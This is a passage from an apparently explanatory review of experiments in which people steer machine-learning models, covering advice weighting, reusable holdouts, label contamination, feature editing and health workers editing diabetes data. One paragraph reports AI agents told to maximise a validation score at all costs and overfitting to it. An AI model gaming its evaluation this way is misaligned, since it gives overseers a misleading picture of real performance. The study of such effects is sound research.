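If the person who saw 0.70 and answered 0.77 ignored the display ($w=0$), the model should go up to 0.89. If they gave the display half the proper weight, the model should go up to 0.84. If they gave it one and a half times the proper weight, their own knowledge points slightly downward, and the model should go down to 0.69. The correct update therefore depends on how much weight they gave the display, which the tool doesn't observe.

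The weight that professionals give to a model's advice varies across studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but note that giving good independent advice a weight of about half is generally rational. On average the AI made the experts more accurate, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

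In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in 227 radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They therefore counted the X-ray's information twice in their own judgment, where no formula in the software can undo it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that when people neglect such an overlap, an informative prediction can make their decisions worse.

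Choosing a better value of $w$ may not be enough either. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people to judge whether faces belonged to someone over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Bayesian updating, even with adjustable weights, predicts the largest changes when people are initially unsure. Two non-Bayesian rules fitted the 60,252 pairs of answers better. The recommendations were verbal, such as "more likely over 21", so people may respond differently to a displayed probability.

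A tool could in principle learn how its users respond. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of methods for turning expert opinion into statistical assumptions, proposes that software treat an expert's answers as data and model how the expert produces them, possibly including the expert's biases. But this requires a record of everything the expert has seen. Daee and colleagues' participants saw one number per keyword. An expert who has spent an hour with histograms, error lists and maps of the training data has learned much more from them, and dividing by the last number shown won't remove that information from the expert's feedback.

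The simplest alternative is to ask experts first and show them the model afterwards. The participants who saw no estimates did about as well as those whose answers went in uncorrected, so hiding the estimates did no measurable harm here. It would have done great harm in the pneumonia case, where doctors could object to the asthma rule only because they had seen it. Their objection didn't use the same data twice, however, because it rested on knowledge of intensive care that the records did not contain.

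### A development set that lasts longer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address the measurement side of the problem. Their reusable holdout is a development set behind a program called Thresholdout. The person can study the training data freely but can learn about the holdout only by asking the program, which handles each version of a model as follows:

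1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, say 4 percentage points plus some random noise, it reports the *training* accuracy. The person learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

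The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that hardly depend on any individual record. If no answer depends much on any single patient in the holdout, nobody can use the answers to fit a model to those particular patients.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features and a label chosen by chance, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest. This model scored over 63% on the holdout. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second test with 20 useful features, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

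Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires a holdout of about 1.1 million records to guarantee, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, that 20 answers are all within 10 percentage points of the truth. Their experiment worked well with 10,000 records, using looser settings than the proof requires, but a hospital with a few hundred patients could rely on neither the guarantee nor the experimental result.

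Later methods reveal less and need fewer records. The method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives only yes-or-no answers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study one that reports only whether a new model beats the best so far. By their formula, about 800 records are enough for 20 model versions with up to seven improvements, at the same 10 points and 95% confidence. In their tests, AI agents building models for eight tasks did at least as well with these one-bit replies as with full scores.

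In ordinary use, Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted little. When the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which proposes a similar yes-or-no scheme for agents that modify themselves, also notes that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. These findings are only partly reassuring for expert steering, because Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples and many visual tools are meant for much smaller datasets.

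These methods also restrict what a visual tool can display. Their guarantee fails if an expert can click on a misclassified patient in the development set and see why the model went wrong. To keep the guarantee, a designer must draw every chart from the training data and show only a yes-or-no signal from the development set.

### When the test labels change

Double use can affect even the test set if the people who label it have seen the model's output. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines, with five people for each quotation. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers graded GPT-4's labels against the majority's labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons,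 but they scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

The task was subjective and the unaided workers often disagreed, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. The higher score isn't evidence of this, because it would also rise if people had accepted bad suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues thought that specialists might be harder to sway than crowd workers. But in *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. If a hospital wants its doctors to check the test labels, they should therefore do so before seeing any of the model's predictions.

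## Experiments in which people choose features or build decision trees

In the kitchen-review experiment, people only rated words, and an algorithm decided how much weight to give their ratings. Other researchers have given people more control, letting them delete a model's features or build the whole model by hand.

### Drawing a decision tree by hand

In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues tested whether people could do without the learning algorithm altogether. They had users build decision trees on a two-dimensional chart and compared the results with classifiers built by standard algorithms. According to Ware's description of *userClassifier*, the version of the tool in the free software package Weka, the user picks two features, and the tool plots the training data against them. The user then draws a polygon around some of the points, which splits the data into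 points inside and outside it. Each part becomes a branch of the tree, and the user can split it again using two other features or hand it over to an algorithm.

Users often built trees that were comparable in accuracy to the algorithms' classifiers. The hand-drawn trees were accurate when a few features were enough for good predictions, but the algorithms did better when many features interacted.

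The two-feature chart probably explains much of this. A dataset with 20 features has 190 such charts, which a patient person can look through. It also has 1,140 combinations of three features, which don't fit on a flat chart. A user can still combine three or more features by splitting one branch after another, but only if some two-feature chart hints at where to start.

The people who achieved the good results weren't experts in the subject, so the results are weaker support for expert steering than they seem. A person can see a cluster on a chart without knowing any medicine or biology. To show what knowledge could add, Ware and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which an "expert user" builds a much more accurate model than the algorithms do. The example shows that knowledge can help, but it doesn't establish that real problems are often like it.

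The sample was also tiny, with only five participants, though a later evaluation of the same tool had 50 (Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel, *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning*, 2022). *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start* (2022) reports that those 50 were university students who had completed seven weeks of material on machine learning, and that the evaluation confirmed several flaws in the tool. The tool shows only two features at a time, never suggests where to split, and hides the tree while the user is working on a chart.

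Estivill-Castro and colleagues give a reason why a person might still choose better splits than an algorithm. Many algorithms choose the split with the highest information gain, which is the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose that every sick patient in the training set scores above 150 on one blood test and every healthy patient scores below 90. On a second test, the sick all score above 101 and the healthy all score below 100. Both tests separate the groups perfectly, so they have the same information gain. A person looking at a chart would prefer the first test, because new patients are less likely to fall on the wrong side of such a wide gap. (Some algorithms, such as support vector machines, look for wide gaps too.)

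Their own experiment did not test whether this makes trees more accurate. They developed a tool that draws each feature as a vertical axis and each case as a line crossing all the axes, then asked 104 people with degrees and programming skills questions about finished trees. In one task, participants had to judge whether a particular case would end up in a particular branch. Those using the new display were right 86.7% of the time and took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 77.5% and 24 seconds for those using an ordinary tree diagram.

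In another task, people estimated how accurate a tree was. Colouring the branches by class made people faster but no more accurate. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 or 19 percentage points either way. After watching videos of both tools, 79.8% preferred the new one to Ware's. The experiment tested how well people read models, but nobody in it built a tree.

### Highlighting useful words

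Text classifiers suit these experiments because their features are words, which most people can judge. For *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues recruited 43 people, mostly students and none with a background in machine learning. Each person saw 24 messages from online discussion groups, six on each of four topics (computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space), with the correct topics marked. They had twelve minutes to highlight any text they thought would help a program sort future messages into these topics. They highlighted 32 features on average, about eight per topic, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu".

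For comparison, the researchers simulated an ideal labeller, which picked the words with the highest information gain for each topic, calculated from all the messages, including those in the test set. No real person could have had that information, so people were almost bound to do worse.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose that 50 of 100 messages are about medicine and a model marks 60 as medical, 44 of them correctly. Its precision is 44/60, or 73%, and its recall, the share of the medical messages it found, is 44/50, or 88%. The F1 score is then

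$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.73 \times 0.88}{0.73 + 0.88} \approx 0.80.$$

Without any highlighted words, three types of classifier had average F1 scores of about 0.64 to 0.65 on unseen messages. Ten ideal words per topic raised the best classifier's score to 0.82. The words that people highlighted also produced statistically significant improvements in all three classifiers, but some scores were about 10% lower than with the same number of ideal words.

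When real people chose the words, the best classifier was a version of naive Bayes, which estimates how typical each word is of each topic. If someone highlights a word for a topic, this version treats the word as if it had appeared a few more times in that topic's messages. Suppose "orbit" appears twice in the training messages about space and never in an equal amount of text about medicine. The program starts every count at 1 to avoid zeros, so "orbit" counts as 3 to 1 evidence for space. If highlighting the word adds nine occurrences, the ratio becomes 12 to 1. With a hundred times as much text, nine extra occurrences would hardly matter, just as the specialist's opinion about relapses hardly mattered with 10,000 patients.

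People and the ideal labeller chose different words. The ideal labeller's top choice for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 people picked. The word probably came from the automatic line "so-and-so writes" above quoted text in replies. If so, it would help to sort these messages but not to recognise medical text elsewhere. People preferred words related in meaning to the topic, but Das and colleagues found that relatedness explained only 4% of the variation in how informative the words were. On average, people's features had less than half the information gain of the ideal ones.

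About 40% of the features people highlighted were new to the program, so an automatic ranking of existing features could not have found them. Adding them improved the scores slightly.

It is harder to say whether highlighting was a good use of people's time. Das and colleagues mention earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues in which judging a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. At that rate, highlighting 32 features would take about as long as labelling six or seven extra messages. The experiment did not test whether those extra messages would have helped as much. It did compare highlighting with letting the algorithm also learn from unlabelled text, another way to make up for scarce labels. Unlabelled text alone made the researchers' algorithm worse on four of six collections, whereas ideal words improved it on all six.

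### When people see the model respond

Das and colleagues' participants never saw how their suggestions affected the program. In Kulesza and colleagues' tool for "explanatory debugging", people could see a classifier's explanations and then add, remove or reweight its words. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) report in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that the explanations helped people understand the classifier better and improve it more effectively. F1 scores generally rose as people gave more feedback, although changing features did not always produce the most accurate classifier. Wu and colleagues also list this tool among those with no separate development set, so some of the improvement may have been overfitting.

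They suspected that fast feedback could make matters worse. A person who reacts to each error or score as it appears may make many changes that each look sensible but don't add up to a better model. This could happen because people trust either their own knowledge or the displayed score too much.

The researchers' first experiment tested how people weigh a word's emotional meaning against a model's scores. They hired 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each of 56 words would help a machine tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, people saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores, one for a model with the word and one for a model without it. The researchers made up all the scores so that they could pair emotional and neutral words equally often with scores that favoured keeping the word and scores that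 favoured dropping it. For "amazing", for example, the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it.

Wu and colleagues summarised people's choices with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.301 + 1.061\,S + 3.464\,P - 0.621\,S P.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person keeps the word, $S$ is how strongly the score favours keeping it, and $P$ is how positive or negative the word is according to a sentiment dictionary. If 1 is the maximum on both scales, as the paper's discussion of the formula suggests, people would keep a neutral word only 44% of the time even when the score strongly favoured keeping it, but would keep an emotional word 85% of the time even when the score was strongly against it. Prior belief clearly outweighed feedback, although people took longer when the two conflicted, so they apparently noticed the conflict.

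### Deleting words one at a time

The second experiment had 25 participants, all students or researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models before. It used a real model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each participant, the experimenters drew 400 film reviews for training and another 100 as a development set. They used the same 2,500 reviews for testing throughout. The model started with about 6,460 features, which were single words and phrases of two or three words.

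Each participant went through the 56 features with the highest information gain, one after another:

1. The program trained one model with the word and one without it.
2. It displayed both models' F1 scores on the development set, along with extracts from reviews that contained the word.
3. The participant judged the word relevant or irrelevant.
4. If the answer was "irrelevant", the program deleted the word and continued with the smaller model.

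After 56 decisions, the average F1 score had risen from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fallen from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. Participants who relied on the development score would have thought they had noticeably improved the model, when on average they had made it no better and perhaps slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the test set was not distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.230$), but this doesn't quite fit their other figures, an average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019. With 25 people, the standard error would be $0.019/\sqrt{25} = 0.0038$. The average change is almost three times that, which normally counts as a reliable difference. So either one of the published figures is wrong or the harm was real but small. In both cases, the participants did not improve the average model.

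Some people improved their models, but the researchers could not find anything these people had done differently, such as keeping more words or particular ones. Even their scores went up and down as they worked through the list.

The practitioners weighed their own beliefs and the scores in much the same way as the crowd workers. They deleted 28.3 words on average, and the score favoured deletion for 25.8. These two sets of words would have had about 13 in common by chance if the practitioners had ignored the score, and they actually had 14.2. In a later questionnaire, the practitioners rated the importance of the score at only 1.96 out of 5. The development score may have risen anyway because they followed it when the difference in score was large.

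The participants were probably right to distrust it. The two scores typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, which on 100 reviews is only a handful of changed predictions. A single word out of 6,460 features is unlikely to matter that much. A random forest also makes random choices each time the program retrains it, so much of what participants saw was probably noise.

Participants also had little opportunity to help. They could remove at most 56 features, and phrases containing a deleted word stayed in the model. Unlike Das and colleagues' participants, they could not add anything. They also knew little about film reviews that the model couldn't learn from 400 examples. The result is good evidence against deleting words one by one, but weaker evidence about whether a doctor could help by knowing why an entire group of records is misleading.

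### Simulated users

To test whether the result depended on their set-up, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations. Some simulated users considered only a word's emotional strength, some only the development score, and some balanced the two as the practitioners had. They deleted features, replaced single words with longer phrases, or changed whatever caused the worst errors on individual documents. The simulations covered film reviews, tweets and spam emails, three learning algorithms, three amounts of data, and four strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Each simulated user continued until the program had rejected 1,000 changes in a row.

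On average, none of the three types of user improved the models, nor did any of the three ways of changing features. Results varied more with the data, with a small gain for film reviews and losses for tweets and spam. With 500 examples, divided between training and development, the simulated users improved the models slightly. With 1,000 examples they made no reliable difference, and with 5,000 they made the models worse. Having more data had a much larger effect than any editing, so Wu and colleagues suggested that people's time might be better spent labelling.

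Users could also improve very strongly regularized models, but only because the regularization had made those models so poor. The edited versions were still worse than ordinary unedited models.

The simulated user had no expertise beyond the sentiment dictionary, which rates "Oscar" as neutral although the word is often high praise in a film review. A phrase's dictionary score was the average of the scores of its separate words. A person who knew the subject could have done better, but the simulations don't measure by how much.

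Wu and colleagues discuss several other limits. Their participants had no stake in the model and might have paid more attention to the score if the project had been their own. They saw only scores and extracts, with no explanation of how the model worked. The program also applied every decision, however unsure the person was. The researchers reject the conclusion that interactive machine learning fails, but they suspect that other tools built around a series of small corrections have similar problems.

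The researchers recommend giving people larger decisions instead. For example, someone who wants a model to find documents about wildcats could give it word embeddings, numerical representations in which "tiger" and "leopard" are already close together, rather than add the names of species one at a time. At the time, only a practitioner who could write code could make that kind of change. The researchers also recommend having people check the quality of the training data and look for patterns in a model's errors.

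### Why rating words helped and deleting them didn't

People's judgements about words improved a model in Daee and colleagues' experiment but not in Wu and colleagues'. The experiments were similar in several ways but differed in how people gave their judgements and how the algorithm used them.

| | Daee and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 45 students and researchers | 25 people with some machine-learning experience |
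| Training reviews | 500 | 400 |
| Features in the model | 824 | about 6,460 |
| Judgement | Probability that each of 70 keywords is relevant | Keep or delete each of 56 words |
| Use of the judgement | Evidence to combine with the data | A command |
| Model updates | One, at the end | After every deletion |
| Error or score on unseen reviews | Squared error fell from 1.835 to 1.744 (uncorrected) | F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.763 |

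The amount of training data can't explain the difference by itself. Wu and colleagues' model was trained on slightly fewer reviews and had almost eight times as many features, so one might have expected it to need more help.

How people express their judgement probably matters more. Suppose the data give 9 to 1 odds that a word is useful, but a person puts the chance at 40%. If the algorithm treats the person's view as independent evidence, the combined odds are $9 \times 0.4/0.6 = 6$ to 1, so the word stays in the model. If the person has to choose between keeping and deleting the word, they will delete it, and the evidence in the data no longer counts. Graded answers, such as probabilities, allow people to be wrong about some words without doing much damage.

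Repeated feedback is another likely cause. Daee and colleagues' participants rated all the keywords before the model changed, and half of them never saw its estimates. Wu and colleagues' participants received 56 new scores, all computed on the same 100 reviews, and a gap opened between development and test scores, as one would expect from overfitting. But overfitting isn't the whole explanation either, because the simulated users who considered only a word's emotional strength ignored the development score and still failed to improve their models. Even without overfitting, deleting words seems to be a poor way to use what people know about them.

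Differences in measurement could also partly explain the results. In Daee and colleagues' experiment, uncorrected feedback reduced the typical error only from 1.35 stars to 1.32. An improvement that small might not show up in a model that only sorts reviews into positive and negative. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar participants the same reviews and the same model, and vary only how participants express their judgements and how often they see a score.

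Other experiments support the idea that advice about features is most useful when data are very scarce. Das and colleagues found their gains with 24 training messages. According to Wu and colleagues, Raghavan and colleagues also found gains from combining judgements about words with active learning, using at most 50 documents. But Raghavan's study had no separate development and test sets, so it is hard to know how well the gains would apply to new documents.

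A gain at this scale doesn't necessarily produce a usable model. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot with 5, 50 or 100 training documents and found a reliable improvement only with 5, where the classifiers were little better than guessing. Their simulated users only changed features, whereas Raghavan and colleagues' method also collected new labels, which may be why it worked with 50 documents.

### Useful words that look wrong

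People may also delete a word because they don't understand why it is useful. In reviews of car accessories, "problems" predicts a positive review, because customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative one, because customers mention fit mainly when a product doesn't fit. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines how people judge words like these.

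The researchers trained classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each, and tested them on 10,000 others. All the classifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.90. The researchers then selected words that were likely to confuse people but whose removal made the classifiers' predictions significantly worse. Deleting these words would therefore have been a mistake, because they were not accidents of the training data.

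The researchers recruited 300 people online and divided them into six groups of 50. Each person decided whether each of four words indicated a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. People without any help identified the sentiment correctly 50% of the time and got both answers right 25% of the time, as expected from random guessing.

The other groups had one or two aids. A pie chart showing what share of the training reviews containing the word were positive led to more correct answers, which is not surprising because it nearly reveals the answer. But people who had only the chart did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people who had no aid. The best results came from combining the chart with sample reviews or with typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word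 "minutes". None of the aids made people more confident in their answers.

Qu and colleagues chose the words because they were confusing, so people would do better on a typical list of features. Nobody in the study changed a model, so the results don't show how people's judgements would affect accuracy. But in tools like the one Wu and colleagues tested, where people relied more on common sense than on the score, they may delete useful words that look wrong. A language model's estimates of how positive or negative each word would seem had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements, so software can predict fairly well which features will look wrong and could warn people before they delete them.

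Checking the features on new data would also help, because a coincidence in the training data should disappear there, while "problems" should remain useful. However, the asthma rule in the pneumonia model would pass the same check, and doctors still had good grounds to reject it. An expert who wants to remove a surprising feature needs similar grounds, not just surprise.

### Which models the results apply to

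All the text classifiers in these experiments treat each word or short phrase in a document as a separate feature. Naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests and logistic regression on word counts are now uncommon for text classification because language models do it better. A language model has no single feature for "problems" that a person could delete, and it can usually distinguish "no problems" from "many problems" by using the whole sentence. The numerical results of Das, Wu and Qu and their colleagues therefore don't transfer directly to current text systems. People who rewrite a language model's instructions may still focus too much on the error in front of them, but these experiments did not test that.

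The findings are more relevant to tables of measurements, such as patient records, where models with named features are still common. Ware and colleagues' experiments used such tables, and an expert can still remove a measurement from a model of patient records as easily as Wu and colleagues' participants removed a word. The main difference is that a nurse may know how the hospital took the measurement, while the participants knew little about film reviews beyond what was in the text.

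## Experiments in which health workers edit the training data

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and their colleagues ran three experiments to test whether health workers can use their knowledge of patient records to improve a diabetes model.

### By hand or by accepting corrections

The diabetes dashboard described earlier comes from the most direct of these tests. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 74 health workers, including doctors, nurses and paramedics, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 37. Everyone saw the same dashboard and had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible, retraining it as often as they liked. The manual group could exclude measurements and set upper and lower limits for the others. The automatic group saw problems that the software had found in the data, with charts from before and after correction, and chose which problems the software should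 fix.

In the manual group, 84% of people ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% in the automatic group. The share of attempts that succeeded was 71% in the manual group and 51% in the automatic group. The test statistic for final accuracy implies that a random member of the manual group would end with a more accurate model than a random member of the automatic group about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Manual editing took more clicks, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they retrained the model, so the manual group's advantage did not come just from trying more often.

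Trust in the system did not change significantly in either group. Scores on a quiz about how the system worked rose significantly in the manual group ($p = 0.019$) but not in the automatic group ($p = 0.093$). The two groups' gains did not differ significantly from each other ($p = 0.68$), so these results are not evidence that manual editing teaches people more.

Everyone in the experiment was a health worker, so it compares two kinds of control but can't show what expertise contributes. People with no medical training might have done just as well with the same sliders. The experiment had no group of ML practitioners and no program that tried the same kinds of edits at random. In *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) mention that more experienced health workers steered more effectively by hand, but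 they give no figures. The full account of the experiment doesn't include this comparison.

The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and reported their own familiarity with the measurements. Sixty of the 74 were in their twenties, and 32 had less than three years' experience in healthcare. The researchers chose a small public dataset of women's records from the 1980s, partly because it has obvious faults. Nurses would have less to fix at a hospital where analysts had already removed the impossible values.

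### What the accuracy figure measures

Bhattacharya and colleagues don't say which patients they used to measure accuracy, only that they measured it in a similar way to an earlier experiment, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), which used the same records of 768 patients. In that experiment, the dashboard displayed the model's accuracy on a test set. The researchers asked participants to make this figure as high as possible and, before finishing, to return to the settings that had produced the highest accuracy. The test set therefore served as a development set, because participants used it to choose the model. Neither paper reports a final measurement on patients whose results had played no part in that choice.

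With so few patients, luck could explain a good deal of the apparent improvement. If a fifth of the 768 were in the test set, it would contain about 154 people, and one extra correct prediction would count as an improvement of 0.65 percentage points in accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit that makes no real difference has a 30% chance of beating the starting score by luck. If the edits are independent, as assumed for the hospital's twenty changes, someone who tries five such edits has a $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$ chance of finding at least one that appears to work. A success rate like the manual group's could therefore arise without any real improvement. A success rate of 0.71 per attempt is harder to explain by luck, although someone who keeps a lucky edit while trying others may continue to score above the starting model because of that edit alone.

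Both groups could benefit from luck, but the manual group could probably benefit more. The dataset has eight measurements, so the manual group had 255 possible selections of measurements, not counting slider settings. If the software offered six corrections, the automatic group had 63 combinations. More varied edits usually produce more varied scores, which matters when people keep the best one. If the scores of five equally good models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it will be about 2.3 points too high.

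Accuracy may also have been an unfair measure for the automatic group. The corrections were meant to improve the quality of the data, and some can reduce accuracy while making the model more useful. For example, a standard remedy for having too few diabetic patients is to add artificial records of them, which makes the model more likely to predict diabetes. If it then finds five more diabetics but raises eight more false alarms, its accuracy falls, although a screening clinic might well prefer it.

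It is also unclear whether the edits changed the test set. If the program removed records with a zero for insulin before dividing the patients into training and test sets, the test may simply have become easier. In practice, the model would also have to make predictions for patients whose insulin nobody had measured.

Some of the improvement may well have been real. Removing impossible values is sensible, and the starting score in EXMOS was probably already slightly too high, because the researchers had compared the test scores of nine candidate models before choosing one. But in the film-review experiment, scores rose on the development set and fell on the test set, so a rising score isn't enough to show that a model has improved. Bhattacharya and colleagues themselves warn that direct control over the training data may lead to overfitting, particularly if AI experts don't validate the result.

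The EXMOS quiz shows how easily people would read too much into the score. Quiz takers saw a model whose accuracy had risen from 80% to 82% and had to choose what this meant. The only sensible option was that the model should be right for 820 of 1,000 patients. That is correct for an untouched test set, but too optimistic if someone has chosen the model because it scored 82%.

### Which explanations helped

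EXMOS compared three dashboards. One described the training data, with the distribution of each measurement, warnings about extreme values and a data-quality score. Another described the model, with feature-importance bars and approximate decision rules. The third combined the two. Participants had 15 minutes and could make both manual edits and automatic corrections. The table gives the share of their attempts that beat the starting score.

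| Dashboard | Participants analysed | Manual attempts | Automatic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 25 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Model only | 27 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Both | 18 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

People with the combined dashboard achieved significantly higher accuracy than either other group, and 16 of the 18 improved the model. They also found the task more demanding. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

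The combined dashboard's advantage may be partly due to who finished the study. The researchers recruited 92 people, randomly assigned each to a dashboard, and then excluded 22 who had left questions unanswered or tasks incomplete. They don't report how many people each group started with. If the groups were about equal, the combined dashboard lost roughly 13 people and the others four to six each. The combined dashboard may have been the most tiring to use, in which case the people who finished may have been unusually capable or determined. If none of the 13 excluded people would have improved the model, the group's success rate would have been about 52% instead of 89%.

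It is less clear whether explaining the data works better than explaining the model. The paper gives success rates of 59.25% for the data-only group and 40% for the model-only group. Those rates correspond to 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25, but the table gives different group sizes, so the researchers probably swapped either the percentages or the sizes. In any case, the difference in final accuracy between these two groups wasn't significant ($p = 0.10$). The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether people needed them.

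Interviews with another 30 health workers suggest why feature-importance bars may not help much. Sixteen participants found explanations of the model insufficient on their own. They tended to judge a measurement by what they knew about diabetes, and one pointed out that some doctors consider insulin important while nurses don't. Another could see that accuracy had risen after an edit but couldn't tell why. By contrast, a chart with suspiciously many zeros gives the user something specific to investigate. Six participants wanted the tool to show more clearly how edits changed the number of patients. This matters because filtering out one bad value also discards the rest of that patient's record.

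### Generating patients from rare groups

A model may also perform badly because some kinds of patients are rare in its training data. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) asked 35 health workers to help correct this in a model trained on 4,303 patient records, with 17 measurements each. Participants looked for under-represented groups and chose how many artificial patients to generate for them. A neural network trained to imitate the real records then produced the new ones. Participants could edit or delete implausible records, such as an obese patient with a very low body mass index, before retraining the model. They could repeat the process within a 30-minute limit.

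The main measure of bias was the representation rate, which is the size of a group divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild form of a disease and 150 with a moderate form, the moderate group's rate is $150/500 = 0.3$. A second measure, coverage, was based on whether each group had enough patients.

Thirty-one of the 35 participants improved both measures, by about 4% and 6% on average, and the other four left them unchanged. This confirms that health workers can operate the tool, but it is weak evidence that the model became fairer. Copying the records of the 150 moderate patients until there were 500 would raise their representation rate to 1 without adding any new information about the disease. Better predictions for patients in the rare groups would be stronger evidence, but the study reports only the model's overall accuracy.

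Overall accuracy started at 93%. Twenty-four of the 35 participants improved it, by a reported average of 2.1%, and nobody made it worse. The researchers also wrote a program that searched for the settings with the best representation and coverage, and its model reached 93.8%. They reported that participants beat this program by an average of 1.3%. These figures are consistent if 2.1% is the average gain for all 35 participants. If it is the average for only the 24 who improved the model, the whole group's lead was closer to 0.6 percentage points.

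The program was also a weak baseline. It was designed for representation instead of accuracy, and, unlike the participants, it did not edit the artificial patients. Participants selected models by watching their accuracy, and the results don't include a separate score for those models on an untouched dataset, although the paper's own guidelines call for a final evaluation on one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the participants' lead came from medical knowledge and how much from repeated attempts.

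Physicians raised the representation rate more than nurses and other health workers did, and people with more than five years' experience of diabetes patients raised it more than those with less. Neither profession nor experience significantly affected accuracy, but the groups were small, with only nine people in the most experienced one, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants who improved accuracy had made more of their edits to diagnostic measurements such as glucose, where the generator apparently made more mistakes. This is consistent with clinical knowledge having helped.

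The edits may also have made the data too regular. The data-quality score fell significantly, mainly because the measurements became more strongly correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that participants had restored real medical relationships missing from the original data. One participant, for example, corrected artificial patients with a very low body mass index and very high blood pressure, because thin people generally have low blood pressure. But some thin people do have high blood pressure, and if health workers correct every exception, the training data will include fewer of the unusual patients the model was supposed to learn about. Comparing the edited records with new data from real patients would show which explanation is right.

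### Rollback and peer approval

Some health workers were aware that their edits could do damage. One participant in the manual-versus-automatic experiment thought that changing medical data directly was too risky. In the EXMOS interviews, three of the 30 participants wanted a history of changes that would let them restore any earlier version, and four wanted colleagues to discuss or approve changes. The researchers recommend both safeguards, along with joint work between health workers and AI experts. None of the three experiments tested these recommendations by comparing people with and without the safeguards.

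Rollback makes it easy to undo an edit that visibly harms the model. It does little to prevent overfitting, because the score doesn't fall when someone overfits to the data used to calculate it. It may make the problem worse by letting people return to the version that scored highest by chance. The EXMOS tool already let people restore the original data, and its instructions were to finish with the settings that had scored highest.

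One nurse suggested that a group of nurses and doctors try out each proposed change and decline it if they see no benefit. If the group judges benefit by the same accuracy figure as the person who proposed the change, it will approve the same edits that raised accuracy by chance. Reviewers could catch more mistakes by asking for a medical reason before seeing the score. They would easily approve removing a blood pressure of zero, but they should reject removing everyone over 80 because accuracy went up.

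### Working with data scientists and an AI agent

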